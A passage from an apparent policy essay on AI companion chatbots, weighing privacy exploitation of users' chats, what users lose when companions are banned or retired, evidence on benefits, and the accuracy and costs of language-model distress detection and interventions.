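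The chats are also valuable to anyone who wants to influence the people who wrote them. Romance-baiting operators have to coax personal details out of each target, while a companion company may already have them on file. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the conversations. By the time of that warning, in mid-November, there was a $10 million buyer. A safeguard that covers only a chatbot's replies would not prevent someone else from using the information people gave it.

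### What users could lose

Many adults value their relationships with chatbots and did not ask for protection from them. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes users who wear engagement rings, have told their children about their AI partners, and are frustrated when other people don't take their feelings seriously. For someone who is housebound or afraid of being judged, a companion may be the easiest way to talk about a bad day. A ban on affectionate chatbots would take this away from people who were never at risk of acting on a delusion.

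The evidence of benefit is mixed. Some of the Danish psychiatric patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, but the warm versions in the steering trial didn't detectably reduce loneliness. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises the possibility that companions mostly help people who already have a strong sense of meaning and purpose. If so, the people who most need company may gain the least. Users may still be right about their own experience, since a relationship can be worth having even if it doesn't measurably reduce loneliness.

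Removing a companion can also hurt people. Users protested strongly when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and some had already complained that updates made their companions forget who they were. After Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, people on Reddit worried about losing years of conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy*. They can export their chats, but the exported file doesn't let them keep talking to their companions.

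These complaints are good evidence that some people are distressed, but they don't show how many, or for how long. People who switched to another chatbot without much distress had little reason to post. Researchers could measure grief better by surveying users before and after a planned change and comparing them with users whose companion stayed the same. This would also help distinguish grief over losing a companion from annoyance at losing a useful product.

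A company could try to avoid these losses by intervening only with users who seem to be in trouble, but it would have to find them first. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well language models recognise users' distress after a conflict with a companion. One set-up caught 44% of the cases without a false alarm. Another caught 78%, but 42% of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. A third also caught 78%, with 22% false alarms, so better instructions can help. Judging by these percentages, there were only about nine real cases, so the rates are very uncertain.

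The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100,000 attached users are in danger, and that a detector identifies 78 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the users who are not in danger, or about 2,000 people. If the chatbot just asks whether they are all right and suggests calling a friend, most of them lose very little. If the company deletes the companion of everyone flagged, it ends about 26 harmless relationships for every dangerous one.

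Small, reversible interventions are preferable when the evidence is uncertain, such as pausing a role play or starting a new conversation without the old story. When a chatbot is urging someone to die or to hurt another person, the company should stop it immediately, even if the user will miss it. Before withdrawing a model from everyone, though, the company usually has time to warn people, let them save their chats and offer human support to those who take the loss badly.
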